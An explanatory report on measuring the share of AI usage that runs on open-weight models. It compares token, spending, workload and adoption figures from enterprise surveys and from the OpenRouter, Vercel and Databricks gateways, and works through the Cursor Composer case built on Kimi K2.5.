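# How much AI usage runs on open-weight models: enterprise workloads, tokens, spending and downloads

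## What a share of AI usage can mean

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's help. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and a large language model often has hundreds of billions of them. Many sources call these models "open source", although the developer often keeps the training data private and the licence may forbid some uses. People can use a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, only through its developer's products or through interfaces the developer licenses. Meta's Llama is an open-weight family, as are the Chinese families DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot AI's Kimi.

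Published estimates of how much AI use runs on open-weight models differ several-fold, sometimes for the same customers in the same month. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) gives three figures for June 2026 from Vercel, whose service routes requests to many different models. Open-weight models handled 29% of the text and accounted for under 4% of spending, and roughly one in eight enterprise customers used at least one of them. These figures are compatible because the first is a share of text, the second a share of spending and the third a share of customers.

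### How companies reach a model

The simplest way to use an open-weight model is to buy access from its developer. Moonshot, for example, sells access to Kimi through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send text to the model and receive its answer. The customer pays by the amount of text. Anthropic sells access to Claude in the same way.

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so companies other than its developer can sell access to it. Inference providers run models on their own hardware and charge customers to use them ("inference" means running a trained model). Two large providers are Together AI and Fireworks AI. According to Constellation Research, Fireworks attributes more than 95% of its traffic to models specialised on customers' own data, so most of what it serves is modified versions of the models that developers released.

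A gateway is a service that passes requests from one customer account to many models and logs the traffic. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) describes one gateway, OpenRouter, which at the time offered more than 300 models from over 60 providers. The customer picks a model, and OpenRouter forwards the request and records the time, the model, the provider and the amount of text (the study used none of the text itself). When an inference provider runs the model, it counts the same request too, so adding a gateway's total to a provider's can count some usage twice.

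Finally, a company can self-host by downloading the weights and running them on hardware it owns or rents. No outside platform then records the traffic or bills for it by the token. Constellation Research expects enterprises to adopt open-weight models faster than they adopt self-hosting, because a provider can handle the hardware and scaling for them. If this forecast is right, a growing share of open-weight use will appear in providers' logs.

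### What a token is

Logs and price lists both use tokens, the units of text that a language model reads or writes. A token is often a short word or part of one. Aubakirova and colleagues separate prompt tokens, the text that goes into the model, from completion tokens, the text that comes out. Reasoning tokens, the working that some models produce before they answer, count as completion tokens. A token total is normally the sum of prompt and completion tokens.

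Token counts measure how much text a model processes, which is only loosely related to how much useful work it does. A model that reasons at length before answering uses more tokens than one that answers the same question tersely. Agents (programs in which a model takes many steps to finish a task) use far more. Constellation Research contrasts a chatbot that calls a model once with an agent that makes 20 or 50 calls to complete a business process. Each call usually includes much of the earlier text, which is counted again every time. A single busy agent can therefore use more tokens than a whole department's chatbots.

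### Four measures, one firm

Workload share is the proportion of a company's AI applications or production use that survey respondents say runs on a given type of model, such as open-weight models. Its accuracy depends on how much those respondents know about their company's AI use.

Token share is the proportion of the text processed on a platform, measured in tokens, that goes through open-weight models. The count is close to exact, but it covers only that platform's customers.

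Spend share is the proportion of money paid for model use that goes to a group of models. It is the measure to use for comparing revenue. Analysts often estimate it by multiplying tokens by list prices, which ignores discounts.

The adoption rate is the proportion of companies that use at least one open-weight model, however little. It measures how widely these models have spread but not how heavily companies use them.

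For example, a hypothetical firm might have ten AI applications, of which the three busiest run on an open-weight model.

| | Applications | Tokens per month | Price per million tokens | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model | 3 | 60 billion | $0.20 | $12,000 |
| Closed models | 7 | 40 billion | $2.00 | $80,000 |
| Open-weight share | 30% | 60% | | 13% |

An adoption rate counts the firm fully, just as it would if the firm ran only open-weight models or ran one on a single neglected test project. A survey of a hundred such firms would yield an adoption rate of 100%, and a newspaper could truthfully report that figure, or 60%, 30% or 13%, depending on the measure.

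Real surveys can combine these measures. For *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, a report from the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) asked respondents what share of their AI workloads used each model. To approximate dollars spent, they weighted the answers by the scale of each enterprise or application and checked the results against published company finances. The invented firm's 30% would become 13% if its applications were weighted by their bills and 60% if they were weighted by tokens. Anyone who reads a weighted figure as a plain count of applications could therefore be wrong by a factor of about two in either direction.

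### From tokens to dollars

Token share and spend share differ only because prices do, and a short formula links them. Let *t* be the open-weight share of tokens, *s* the open-weight share of spending, and *r* the average price of an open-weight token divided by the average price of a closed one. If the firm uses *N* tokens and a closed token costs *P*, it pays *tN* × *rP* for open-weight models and (1 − *t*)*N* × *P* for closed ones. Divide the first amount by the sum of the two, and *N* and *P* cancel:

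*s* = *tr* / (*tr* + 1 − *t*)

For the invented firm, *t* is 0.6 and *r* is 0.1, so *s* is 0.06 / 0.46, or 13%. When prices are equal, open-weight models' share of spending equals their share of tokens. When open-weight tokens cost a tenth as much, they must make up about 91% of all tokens to account for half of spending.

Spend share can also change without any change in usage. If the closed developers halve their prices, *r* doubles to 0.2 and the firm's open-weight spend share rises from 13% to 23%, although no application has changed models.

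Rearranging the formula gives the price ratio from the two shares: *r* = *s*(1 − *t*) / (*t*(1 − *s*)). Vercel's June figures imply that an open-weight token there cost, on average, at most about a tenth as much as a closed one.

That ratio is an average over everything customers did, and it does not appear in any price list. For example, Cursor's *Composer* page lists its coding model Composer 2.5 at $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens. A customer who uses nine input tokens for every output token pays an average of $0.70 per million tokens, while one who uses equal amounts pays $1.50. The model's fast mode costs six times as much. So two analysts with the same token counts and price list can calculate rather different spending shares if they assume different mixes of input and output.

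### Which models count as open

All four measures depend on a rule for classifying models as open or closed. Aubakirova and colleagues label a model open if its weights are publicly available, and closed if it can be accessed only through a restricted API. A model therefore keeps the same label regardless of who serves it.

Suppose the invented firm buys its 60 billion open-weight tokens from Moonshot itself. It never touches the weights, and its contract looks much like a contract for Claude. Under the rule all 60 billion tokens still count as open, which seems right: the firm could move to a provider that has no dealings with Moonshot and get the same model there. But a survey that asks whether a company "runs open models" may well get a no from this firm, because the person answering thinks of downloads and servers. Its three applications would then drop out of the workload share and the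 firm would drop out of the adoption rate. (A developer can also serve a newer version than the one it has released. Those tokens are closed until the weights come out.)

Classifying AI usage by company can miscount it, because some labs sell closed models and also release open-weight ones. OpenAI, best known for its closed GPT models, has released the weights of its GPT-OSS series. Aubakirova and colleagues rank the ten largest developers of open-weight models on OpenRouter by tokens, and OpenAI and Google together account for about 7% of the ten developers' tokens. An analyst who classified both companies as closed would count those tokens as closed usage. The opposite error occurs when a lab known for open weights keeps its best model closed and an analyst counts that model's usage as open.

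A company that runs GPT-OSS through Fireworks pays Fireworks, so a spending total based on model developers' revenue can miss that money. Tully and colleagues leave inference and model serving out of their estimate of total generative AI spending, and they name Fireworks as an example.

### Cursor's coding model

The hardest case is a closed product built on an open-weight model. Cursor makes a coding tool in which AI models write and edit software. *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* (Smith, 2026) reported at the start of December that SpaceX had renamed it Grok Build. Composer is Cursor's own line of coding models.

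For some time, nobody outside Cursor could tell whether its Composer models were built on an open-weight model. When the first Composer appeared in October 2025, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison noted that Cursor had not said whether it trained the model from scratch or started from an open-weight one. Asked directly, a Cursor researcher said only that the team was focusing on the later stages of training, an answer that Willison (2025) called evasive. In March 2026 Cursor launched Composer 2, again without naming a base model. Users then spotted references to Kimi and pressed the company, which confirmed that it had started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Moonshot publicly congratulated Cursor in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2026), that described an authorised commercial partnership in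 which Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks.

The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the team built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, a model with 1.04 trillion parameters. The team chose it after comparing candidate base models on their grasp of Cursor's own code, their coding knowledge and their ability to track a program's state. They continued its training on a large body of mostly code. Then they applied reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens behavior that scores well, in environments that imitate real Cursor sessions. This second stage updated all the parameters, so downloading Kimi K2.5 does not give someone Composer 2.

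Composer 2.5, still on offer in December 2026, starts from the same Kimi K2.5 weights and is available only inside Cursor's own product. Cursor's *Models & Pricing* page also lists Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 as the company's own models. Cursor trained Grok 4.5 jointly with SpaceXAI, according to *Introducing Grok 4.5*, and the *Grok 4.6* page describes the base shared by 4.5 and 4.6 as "pretrained from scratch". The claim that "Cursor runs on a Chinese model" is therefore true of Composer but not of Grok 4.5 or 4.6.

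By the rule above, Composer is closed, since nobody outside Cursor can download its weights. That classification is useful for finding out what users are free to run themselves or take to another provider, but it is wrong for measuring how much AI use depends on the release of open weights, because Composer 2.5 was built from such a release. A Cursor vice-president told users that only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 went into the base model, eWeek reported, and Cursor attributes 85% of the compute for Composer 2.5 to its own additional training. Those percentages describe how much work Cursor added and can't be used to divide Composer's usage into open and closed shares.

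The choice can change the numbers a lot. Suppose one of the invented firm's seven closed applications is a coding tool of this kind, and it handles 10 billion of the 40 billion closed tokens at the usual $2.00 per million. Reclassifying it as open raises the workload share from 30% to 40%, the token share from 60% to 70%, and the spend share from 13% to 35%. The spend share changes most because these tokens are billed at a closed model's price. The firm already counts as an adopter, so its adoption status doesn't change, but another firm whose only such model was Composer would become an adopter, perhaps without anyone there knowing it.

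Bills don't help much here. Cursor's paid plans include a weekly pool of usage for a flat fee, so many Composer tokens have no separate price. In the tool's "Cost" mode, according to Cursor, a request is recorded as one for a Cursor model whichever model serves it. Gateway logs don't help either, because customers can't reach Composer through an outside gateway. If Fireworks still hosts Composer, as Moonshot's statement suggests it did at launch, the Fireworks total that Constellation Research cites in its case for open-weight adoption includes Composer tokens. A manager filling in a survey would most likely report the same usage as closed.

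## What companies report in surveys

Surveys can cover self-hosted models, which gateways miss, but the surveyors have to convert the answers into an open-weight share. Two venture capital firms, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and Menlo Ventures, have repeatedly surveyed companies about the AI models they use.

### Preference and use in a16z's surveys

In early 2024, many executives wanted to use open-weight models much more than they did. *16 Changes to the Way Enterprises Are Building and Buying Generative AI* (Wang and Xu, 2024), written for a16z, draws on interviews with dozens of leaders at Fortune 500 and other top enterprises and a survey of 70 more. Among survey respondents, 46% preferred or strongly preferred open-weight models. In the interviews, nearly 60% of AI leaders were interested in using them more, or in switching to them once fine-tuned versions (trained further, often on a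 company's own data) roughly matched closed models. Some companies were aiming for an even split between open and closed models.

Actual use was far lower. Wang and Xu estimated that closed models held 80–90% of the market in 2023, with most of that share going to OpenAI, which leaves 10–20% for open-weight models. They did not say whether they measured market share by workloads, tokens or dollars. More than a quarter of respondents hosted models themselves, probably to run open-weight ones, but that figure is closer to an adoption rate and is consistent with open-weight models having a small share of total use.

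Much of the interest also depended on open-weight models catching up, so executives who said they would switch on that condition were partly guessing about future models. In 2024, executives said they were attracted by control over their data and the ability to customise a model, both well ahead of cost.

Customisation mattered less a year later. *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 chief information officers in 15 industries, with answers as of 8 May 2025. Models had improved and could take in longer texts, so many companies now put their data into the prompt instead of fine-tuning a model on it. Most enterprises chose open-weight models mainly for highly cost-sensitive work, though cheap closed models were also available for it, such as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash at 26 cents per million tokens. Llama and Mistral (a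 French open-weight family) were more common at the largest companies, which often preferred to run models on their own premises. Despite the publicity around DeepSeek that year, 3% of the enterprises used it in production, compared with 23% for OpenAI's o3.

In January 2026, a16z published its third survey, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026), which covered 100 executives at companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. More than a third preferred closed models, a preference that had grown steadily since the first survey. Their reasons included data security, which in 2024 had been an argument for open weights. The remaining respondents may prefer open models or have no preference, so this result doesn't show whether the share preferring open-weight models has changed from the 46% reported two years earlier.

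OpenAI received about 56% of these companies' spending on models. For 2026, the executives expected OpenAI to get 53% and Anthropic and Google 18% each, according to a chart from the survey that The Decoder reproduced. That leaves 11% for every other developer, including closed ones such as xAI. So open-weight models could get at most about 11% of the expected spending, not counting the few that OpenAI and Google release or what companies spend on hardware for self-hosting.

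None of these surveys followed a fixed group of companies. Wang and Xu put average spending on models in 2023 at $7 million among the companies they spoke to. In the 2026 survey, the average rose from about $4.5 million to about $7 million over two years. Either the later respondents were smaller spenders or the two surveys counted spending differently. The 2026 respondents came from a vendor's database, not a random sample, and a16z warns that they may over-represent companies that are ahead in adopting AI.

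### Menlo's four figures

Menlo has published an overall open-weight share four times since late 2024, based on surveys that differ a good deal. The shares were, in order, 19%, 13%, 11% and 19%, an apparent dip and full recovery.

| Published | Respondents | Survey dates | Weighting | Unit | Open-weight share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 600 US IT decision-makers at firms with 50 or more staff | 24 September–8 October 2024 | None stated | "Usage" | 19% |
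| July 2025 | 150 technical decision-makers at enterprises and startups | 30 June–10 July 2025 | By scale of application | Production workloads | 13% |
| December 2025 | 495 US enterprise AI decision-makers | 7–25 November 2025 | By scale of application, checked against company finances | Approximate dollars | 11% |
| November 2026 | About 400 US enterprise decision-makers | 8–26 September 2026 | By volume, as in any token share | Tokens | 19% |

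The first figure comes from Menlo Ventures' *2024: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (2024), which put the open-weight share one point lower than in 2023. For the mid-2025 update, Menlo Ventures defined an enterprise as an organisation with at least 5,000 employees and included startups that had raised at least $5 million. A company with 200 staff and no venture funding could therefore appear in the 2024 sample but not in the 2025 one. Menlo said the July figure measured "production AI usage, not spend". Four months later, Tully and colleagues asked a similar question but converted the answers to approximate dollars.

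Even within the December 2025 report, Tully and colleagues switch units. They give Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27% and Google 21% of enterprise spending on language models, but call the 88% total a share of API usage.

### Whether the share fell in 2025

Menlo Ventures attributed part of the fall to stagnation in Llama, the most widely used open-weight family in the enterprise. Llama 4 disappointed customers when Meta released it in April 2025, and by December Meta had still not followed it with another major release. In July Menlo had also estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by nine to 12 months, and reported that companies found them technically hard to deploy. One respondent had built prototypes on Llama and DeepSeek but moved every production workload to closed models because the open ones could not keep up.

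Chinese developers had meanwhile released many of the strongest new open-weight models, but enterprises were reluctant to use Chinese companies' APIs, and few seem to have rented the same models from American inference providers instead. DeepSeek had 1% of workloads in July, compared with Llama's 9%. In December, all Chinese models together had about 1% of API usage, or a tenth of the open-weight total. Llama's share was falling, but the models that outperformed it were not yet replacing it in large companies.

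This account is plausible, but the survey evidence for the size of the fall is weak. For a simple random sample of *n* respondents and a share *p*, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 150 respondents and a share of 13%, the margin is 5.4 percentage points either way. The formula treats each company as using only open or only closed models, so it overstates the error where companies use a mix.

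On the same assumptions, the margins of error for the other two surveys are 3.1 points in 2024 and 2.8 points in December 2025. The 6-point drop from 19% to 13% is slightly smaller than its margin of 6.2 points, so chance alone could barely explain it. Chance could easily explain the further 2-point drop from 13% to 11%. Only the full 8-point drop from 19% to 11% clearly exceeds its margin of 4.2 points.

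Weighting makes the margins wider. If 15 of the 150 respondents ran applications large enough to carry half of the total weight, the sample would be about as informative as 54 equally weighted answers, and the margin on 13% would grow to 9 points. This is only an illustration, because Menlo has not published its weights, but AI spending does seem to be concentrated. SaaStr's *AI Spend Hit $177 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that in the 2026 survey the average enterprise spent about 2.5 times its planned AI budget and the median enterprise only about 1.2 times, because a small group of heavy users accounts for much of the total.

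A change of unit could also lower the share, just as the invented firm's open-weight share is 30% when measured by workloads and 13% when measured by spending. If Menlo's 2024 figure was close to a plain count of usage and its December 2025 figure was close to a share of spending, the share could drop by several points without any company changing its models.

Open-weight models probably lost some share in large companies during 2025. Llama had stalled, and a16z's respondents were moving towards closed models over the same period. But the decline from 19% to 11% does not measure how much share they lost.

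### The unit of the 2026 figure

Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) puts open-weight models at 19% of usage but only 4% of spending. On the same page, Anthropic has 55% of enterprise API spending, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. That leaves 5% for all other providers, so the 19% cannot be a share of spending.

According to *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍！* (岳, 2026), a report for a Chinese business newspaper, open-weight models rose from 11% to 19% of the tokens US enterprises used between September 2025 and September 2026, but fell from 6% to 4% of those enterprises' spending on models.

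The growth rates fit this reading. The number of open-weight tokens grew 22.5-fold over the year and the number of closed tokens 12.1-fold, according to 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), an article from a Chinese news site. Start with 11 open-weight tokens and 89 closed ones:

11 × 22.5 = 247.5 and 89 × 12.1 = 1,076.9

247.5 / (247.5 + 1,076.9) = 18.7%

That rounds to 19%, so both the 11% and the 19% behave as token shares.

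In September 2026, the average price per million tokens was $0.13 for open-weight models and $0.70 for closed ones. At those prices, a 19% share of tokens works out to 4.2% of spending, in line with Menlo's 4%. The match shows that Menlo's figure is a share of spending rather than tokens, but it does not show that the token share and prices are correct, because Menlo may well have calculated its figure from the same data.

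In December 2025, Tully and colleagues presented 11% as open-weight models' approximate share of spending, but the 2026 report gives 11% as their share of tokens in 2025 and 6% as their share of spending. Menlo may have relabelled its old number, or a new calculation may have produced the same number by coincidence. The 2026 report still gives the three big laboratories 40%, 27% and 21% for 2025, which leaves 12% for everyone else. Open-weight models made up nearly all of that remainder in the original report but half of it in the new one.

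The four headline figures therefore don't form a single series. The only comparable figures are the token share, which rose from 11% to 19% in a year, and the spend share, which fell from 6% to 4%. Neither goes back to 2024, so the 19% token share in 2026 isn't evidence that open-weight models have regained their 2024 position.

### How tokens rose while the spend share fell

Prices explain the gap between the two trends. *Anthropic投资人：美国企业的开源支出账单近9成流向中国公司* (2026), by the Chinese financial news agency 财联社, gives an average open-weight price of $0.45 per million tokens a year earlier. With that price and the two shares for 2025, the formula gives a closed price of about $0.87 at the time. Because the published shares are rounded, the closed price could have been anywhere from roughly $0.75 to $1.00. So the open-weight price fell by about 70% and the closed price by perhaps a fifth. Spending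 grew about 6.5-fold on open-weight tokens and nearly tenfold on closed ones.

A single company's switch can have the same effect. Lindy, a startup with 25 employees, changed its default model from Claude to DeepSeek-V4 in June 2026, according to 凤凰网's *狂降95%成本！美国大厂疯狂“白嫖”中国AI，背后真相却让人心酸* (2026). The switch cut its inference bill, which had been larger than its payroll, by about 95%. A customer like this moves all its tokens from closed to open-weight models, but open-weight models gain only about a twentieth of the spending that closed developers lose.

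The token totals probably come from a market model rather than the survey answers. 观察者网 gives the open-weight volume as about 2,900 trillion tokens a month, a figure 400 executives could not report from memory. 财联社 calls the 19% a share of a platform's tokens without naming the platform. It can't be OpenRouter alone, because OpenRouter handles only about 700 trillion tokens a month, a quarter of the open-weight volume. That total is based on Menlo Ventures' figure of 130.9 trillion tokens a week for agents, which it puts at 80% of OpenRouter's usage. A larger survey would do little to improve the estimate, because the main uncertainty lies in the model.

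### Chinese models and the reasons for the rise

Chinese models went from about 10% of enterprise open-weight use in late 2025 to 89% of open-weight spending in September 2026. Kimi had 61% of that spending, followed by DeepSeek with 15%, GLM (from the Chinese developer Zhipu) with 11%, Llama with 7% and Qwen with 3%. The 2025 figure measures use and the 2026 figure measures spending, but that difference could not plausibly explain a change this large.

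Chinese models took 89% of spending on open-weight models, which made up 4% of all model spending. Their share of the total was therefore about 3.6%, as 凤凰网 points out, though news reports have made it sound larger.

Not all of that money went to Chinese companies. Lindy pays an inference provider, Atlas Cloud, for computing and pays DeepSeek nothing for the model. At $0.13 per million tokens, 2,900 trillion tokens a month would cost about $4.5 billion a year, and Kimi's 61% of that would be about $2.8 billion. Moonshot's annualised revenue from all its customers had only just passed $1 billion in August, according to 凤凰网. The dates and markets covered may not match exactly, but the difference is about what one would expect if other companies host much of the Kimi that enterprises use.

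Menlo attributes the rise to price, better models and the control that open weights give developers. It now puts the quality gap between Chinese open-weight models and the leading American ones at 1–4%, according to 凤凰网. Menlo's explanation differs markedly from the July 2025 finding by Menlo Ventures that companies picked the strongest model available and did not use price cuts to save money. Companies may choose a cheaper model if it is nearly as good as the best, even if they would not choose one that is a year behind.

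Control seems less likely to explain so much growth. It lets a company train a model further for its own tasks, but 观察者网 reports that only 10% of AI developers did this in 2026, up from 6% in 2025, and that 91% of those relied on outside partners. A few of these developers may be very heavy users, though. Menlo's example is Cursor, and Menlo may have counted usage of Cursor's Composer model in Kimi's 61%.

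### The investors' stakes

Menlo has invested in Anthropic and OpenRouter, and it marks both as portfolio companies in its reports. Its stake in Anthropic gives it a reason to welcome evidence that companies pay for closed models. Its stake in OpenRouter gives it a weaker incentive in the other direction, since OpenRouter sells access to both open-weight and closed models. An interested party therefore made the judgement calls, such as how to weight respondents and how to adjust the results against company finances. This does not imply that Menlo altered its data, and the figures above come with disclosures that let readers catch the changes of unit.

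In November 2025, a survey by Menlo, which has invested in Anthropic, put Anthropic's share of spending at 40% and OpenAI's at 27%. Two months later, a survey by a16z, which has invested in OpenAI, put OpenAI's share at about 56%. Differences in the samples explain at least some of this gap. The a16z survey covered only large companies and left out AI coding startups, while Menlo's weights also covered startups' applications, and Anthropic was strongest in coding.

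Menlo and a16z roughly agree on the share held by open-weight models. Menlo first estimated it at 11% for 2025 and later at 6%, while the expectations of a16z's respondents for 2026 leave open-weight models at most about 11%. Both firms own part of a developer of closed models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same result from two surveyors with no stake in it.

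## What gateway traffic shows

Gateways log every request, so their data doesn't depend on people's memory of which models their company uses. But each gateway's logs cover only its own customers, and customers differ a great deal. In July 2026, open-weight models handled 36% of tokens on Vercel's gateway but reportedly only 7.3% on the gateway run by Databricks, which sells software for storing and analysing company data.

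### OpenRouter until late 2025

Aubakirova and colleagues analysed OpenRouter's records of more than 100 trillion tokens. By late 2025, open-weight models handled about a third of the tokens. Their average for the year to November was just under 27%, with Chinese open-weight models at 13.0% and other open-weight models at 13.7%. Closed models from outside China averaged 70%, which leaves about 3% for closed Chinese models.

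Chinese open-weight models' share of weekly tokens rose from as little as 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. Open-weight use jumped when developers released strong models such as DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, and the gains lasted beyond the first weeks. Aubakirova and colleagues interpret these lasting gains as a sign of production use.

Roleplay, in which the model plays a character in a story or conversation, made up about 52% of open-weight tokens. That estimate is based on a limited sample from mid-2025. OpenRouter ran the first 1,000 characters of about 0.25% of prompts through a Google text classifier, and only for customers who had agreed to share data in return for a discount. The PDF of the study counts adult content as roleplay, while the web version lists it separately.

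If open-weight models handled a third of OpenRouter's tokens and 52% of those were roleplay, their other uses made up 16% of all tokens. If closed models did no roleplay, open-weight models would have handled about 19% of non-roleplay tokens, and any roleplay on closed models would raise that share. The open-weight share outside roleplay was therefore probably between a fifth and a third.

Aubakirova and colleagues also found only a weak link between a model's price and its usage. Comparing models can hide a strong effect of price, because expensive models tend to be better and their quality attracts users despite the price. Vercel's data, which follow the same teams from month to month, show large moves towards cheaper models.

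### OpenRouter in 2026

By June 2026, open-weight models had a clear majority on OpenRouter. Tunguz, a venture capitalist, put their share at 69.1% in one week that month, counting only traffic from named open and closed models, but cautioned that open models were still a fraction of AI use overall.

陈 (2026) reported in *Chinesische Modelle führen bei der weltweiten wöchentlichen KI-Nutzung* that Chinese models processed 62.2 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in one week of September, while American models processed 14.2 trillion. Space Bunny Alpha, a model from an anonymous developer, processed almost 14 trillion. Together they processed about 90 trillion tokens that week, nearly as many as the 2025 study covered in two years.

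Some Chinese models are closed, so these figures give only rough limits. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and Zhipu's GLM 5.3 Flash, both of which Databricks lists as open-weight, accounted for 35.9 trillion tokens, or 40% of the total. If every Chinese model was open-weight and no other model was, the open-weight share would be 69%. But the 90 trillion total may leave out less popular models. Menlo's 2026 figures imply about 164 trillion tokens a week on OpenRouter, which would reduce the two models' share to 22%.

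### Vercel's monthly index

Vercel hosts web applications, and its gateway gives their developers access to hundreds of models. Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* (2026) drew on seven months of traffic, up to April, from more than 200,000 teams. Later editions each added a month, with Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) covering June and its *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) covering July. Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026) provides the figures for August, when open-weight models first passed half of all tokens.

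| Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Price of an open-weight token relative to a closed one |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | under 4% | at most a third |
| June | 29% | just under 4% | about a tenth |
| July | 36% | 8.6% | about a sixth |
| August | 56% | 14% | about an eighth |

The last column is calculated from the two shares using the formula given earlier. Vaughan-Nichols (2026) calculated the same ratio for August in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* and found that closed tokens cost about 7.8 times as much as open-weight ones. Vercel describes the June open-weight price as a tenth of the gateway's average, but the shares it reports imply a tenth of the closed price and about a seventh of the average.

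The ratio rose in July mainly because open-weight tokens became more expensive. The gateway's average price per token fell 13.6% that month. Given that fall and the shares in the table, the average open-weight token cost about 50% more than in June, while the average closed token cost about 9% less. Most of the increase came from two new models, Zhipu's GLM 5.2, released in June, and Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July. Customers paid more than eleven times as much per token for them as for DeepSeek's models.

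Vercel (2026) reported that the average price fell another 23.2% in August. If the August shares are accurate, open-weight tokens became about 20% cheaper and closed ones about 5% more expensive.

Closed models handled more traffic in July even as the open-weight share rose. Total tokens on the gateway grew 59%, with open-weight tokens roughly doubling and closed tokens growing by about 43%. Google's tokens, however, fell by about 29% from June as its share dropped from 24.0% to 10.7%, and most of the lost share went to DeepSeek. The change was largest in consumer products such as personal assistants, where Google's cheap model, Gemini Flash, had carried much of the volume.

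Vercel attributes all of July's fall in average price to customers choosing different models, since the price would have stayed about the same with June's mix. Vercel also followed several thousand teams that each used over 10 million tokens in both months. Three-quarters of them moved at least a tenth of their usage to different models.

In October, heise online (2026) reported that the open-weight share had passed 70% for the first time, presumably in September's traffic. If open-weight tokens still cost an eighth as much as closed ones, 70% of tokens would come to about 23% of spending. Cawley (2026) reported in November, in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*, that models on Vercel's gateway had a half-life of about six weeks and that most traffic ran on models less than two months old. So one popular release, open or closed, could move the monthly open-weight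 share by many points.

### Whether a new definition explains August

Until July, Vercel used two different rules for counting open-weight models. Its token and spend shares included only traffic to four developers that serve their own models on the gateway: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu. This excluded Moonshot's Kimi when another provider served it, and all traffic to Qwen, GPT-OSS and Google's open-weight Gemma. The adoption rate, which was one in eight enterprise customers in June, covered all of these models regardless of who served them.

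The published token shares up to July are therefore probably too low. If Vercel began counting by model in its August figures, part of the rise from 36% to 56% would come from the new rule. Kitson gives April's share as 13%, while Vercel first published 11%, which suggests a change. Vercel warns that it may revise earlier months, so better data could also explain the difference.

Even if the rule did change, most of the rise was probably real. The wider rule would have added 2 points to April's share. Adding 2 points to July's share brings it to 38%, and raising it in the same proportion as April's brings it to about 43%. That leaves a rise of 13 to 18 points in August. The true rise would be smaller if other providers had served a growing part of the open-weight traffic since April.

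Daily figures reported by Constellation Research also show a large rise, from 28.4% on 24 June to 62% on 22 August. It puts the share over the latest two months at about half. The monthly shares of 29%, 36% and 56% would average only about 45% over those two months if volume grew as fast in August as in July. July's share may therefore have been a few points above 36% under whatever method was used for the daily figures.

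### Where the money stays

In August, when open-weight models processed most of the tokens on Vercel's gateway, Anthropic received 64% of spending. In July, it received 65% of spending on 30% of tokens, and its tokens cost 4.4 times the average for all other developers' tokens. In coding alone, DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the tokens, while Anthropic received more than 80% of spending.

Vercel's explanation is that customers pay more where mistakes would do more harm. In June, business applications used 46% of the gateway's tokens and accounted for 60% of spending, while consumer applications used 43% of tokens and accounted for 26% of spending. A token in a business application therefore cost about twice as much as one in a consumer application. Vercel also argues that customers aren't locked in, because switching models takes one line of code. But checking that a cheaper model does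 the job takes much longer, so some customers may be paying for expensive models because they haven't tested cheaper ones.

Open-weight models vary widely in price. V4 Flash, the cheapest DeepSeek model, cost a sixteenth of the gateway's average price per token in July. If all of DeepSeek's tokens were sold at that price, its quarter of the gateway's tokens would make up about 1.6% of spending. The other three developers would then account for about 7% of spending with about 11% of tokens, so their average price per token would be nearly two-thirds of the gateway average. That is close to the price of Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's cheapest model, and well above that of OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano, which cost a sixth of the average.

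The open-weight spend share therefore depends on which models customers add. Replacing Gemini Flash with V4 Flash barely changes that share, however many tokens a team uses, but moving agents from Claude Opus to Kimi K3 raises it noticeably.

### Databricks' enterprise customers

Databricks' AI index uses data from thousands of enterprises that use its Unity Gateway. Open-weight models' share of tokens in the index reportedly rose from 7.3% in July 2026 to 30.9% in November.

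These customers probably resemble large enterprises more than the other two gateways' customers do. An individual can open an OpenRouter account in minutes, and Vercel's customers include many teams building consumer products. A company usually uses Unity Gateway because it already keeps its data with Databricks and wants to control how its staff and software use AI. Such companies also tend to review a model's security and legal terms before allowing it, which may be one reason their open-weight share was so low in July.

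Databricks classifies by model, so GPT-OSS and Gemma count as open-weight. But its comparison of open and closed models covers only those that Databricks hosts, and leaves out requests that the gateway forwards to outside providers. If a company connected the gateway to its own Anthropic account, the closed total would not include those requests. If forwarded traffic were half as large as hosted traffic, and all of it went to closed models, the open-weight share would fall from 30.9% to about 21%.

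The rise is stronger evidence than the level, unless customers also changed how much traffic they forward. It means the move to open-weight models in the second half of 2026 reached well beyond startups and hobbyists. Menlo's September figure, 19% of enterprise tokens, lies between Databricks' figures for July and November.

### What skews gateway shares

A company that uses only Claude has little reason to go through a gateway, because it can buy from Anthropic directly, and its tokens then don't appear in gateway data. Gateways attract customers who want several models. The Vercel teams with the most requests regularly used 35 each, on average. If gateways carried 5% of all tokens and 60% of those went to open-weight models, while only 10% of tokens elsewhere did, the overall open-weight share would be 12.5%. Gateways also miss self-hosted use, and counting it would raise the open-weight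 share.

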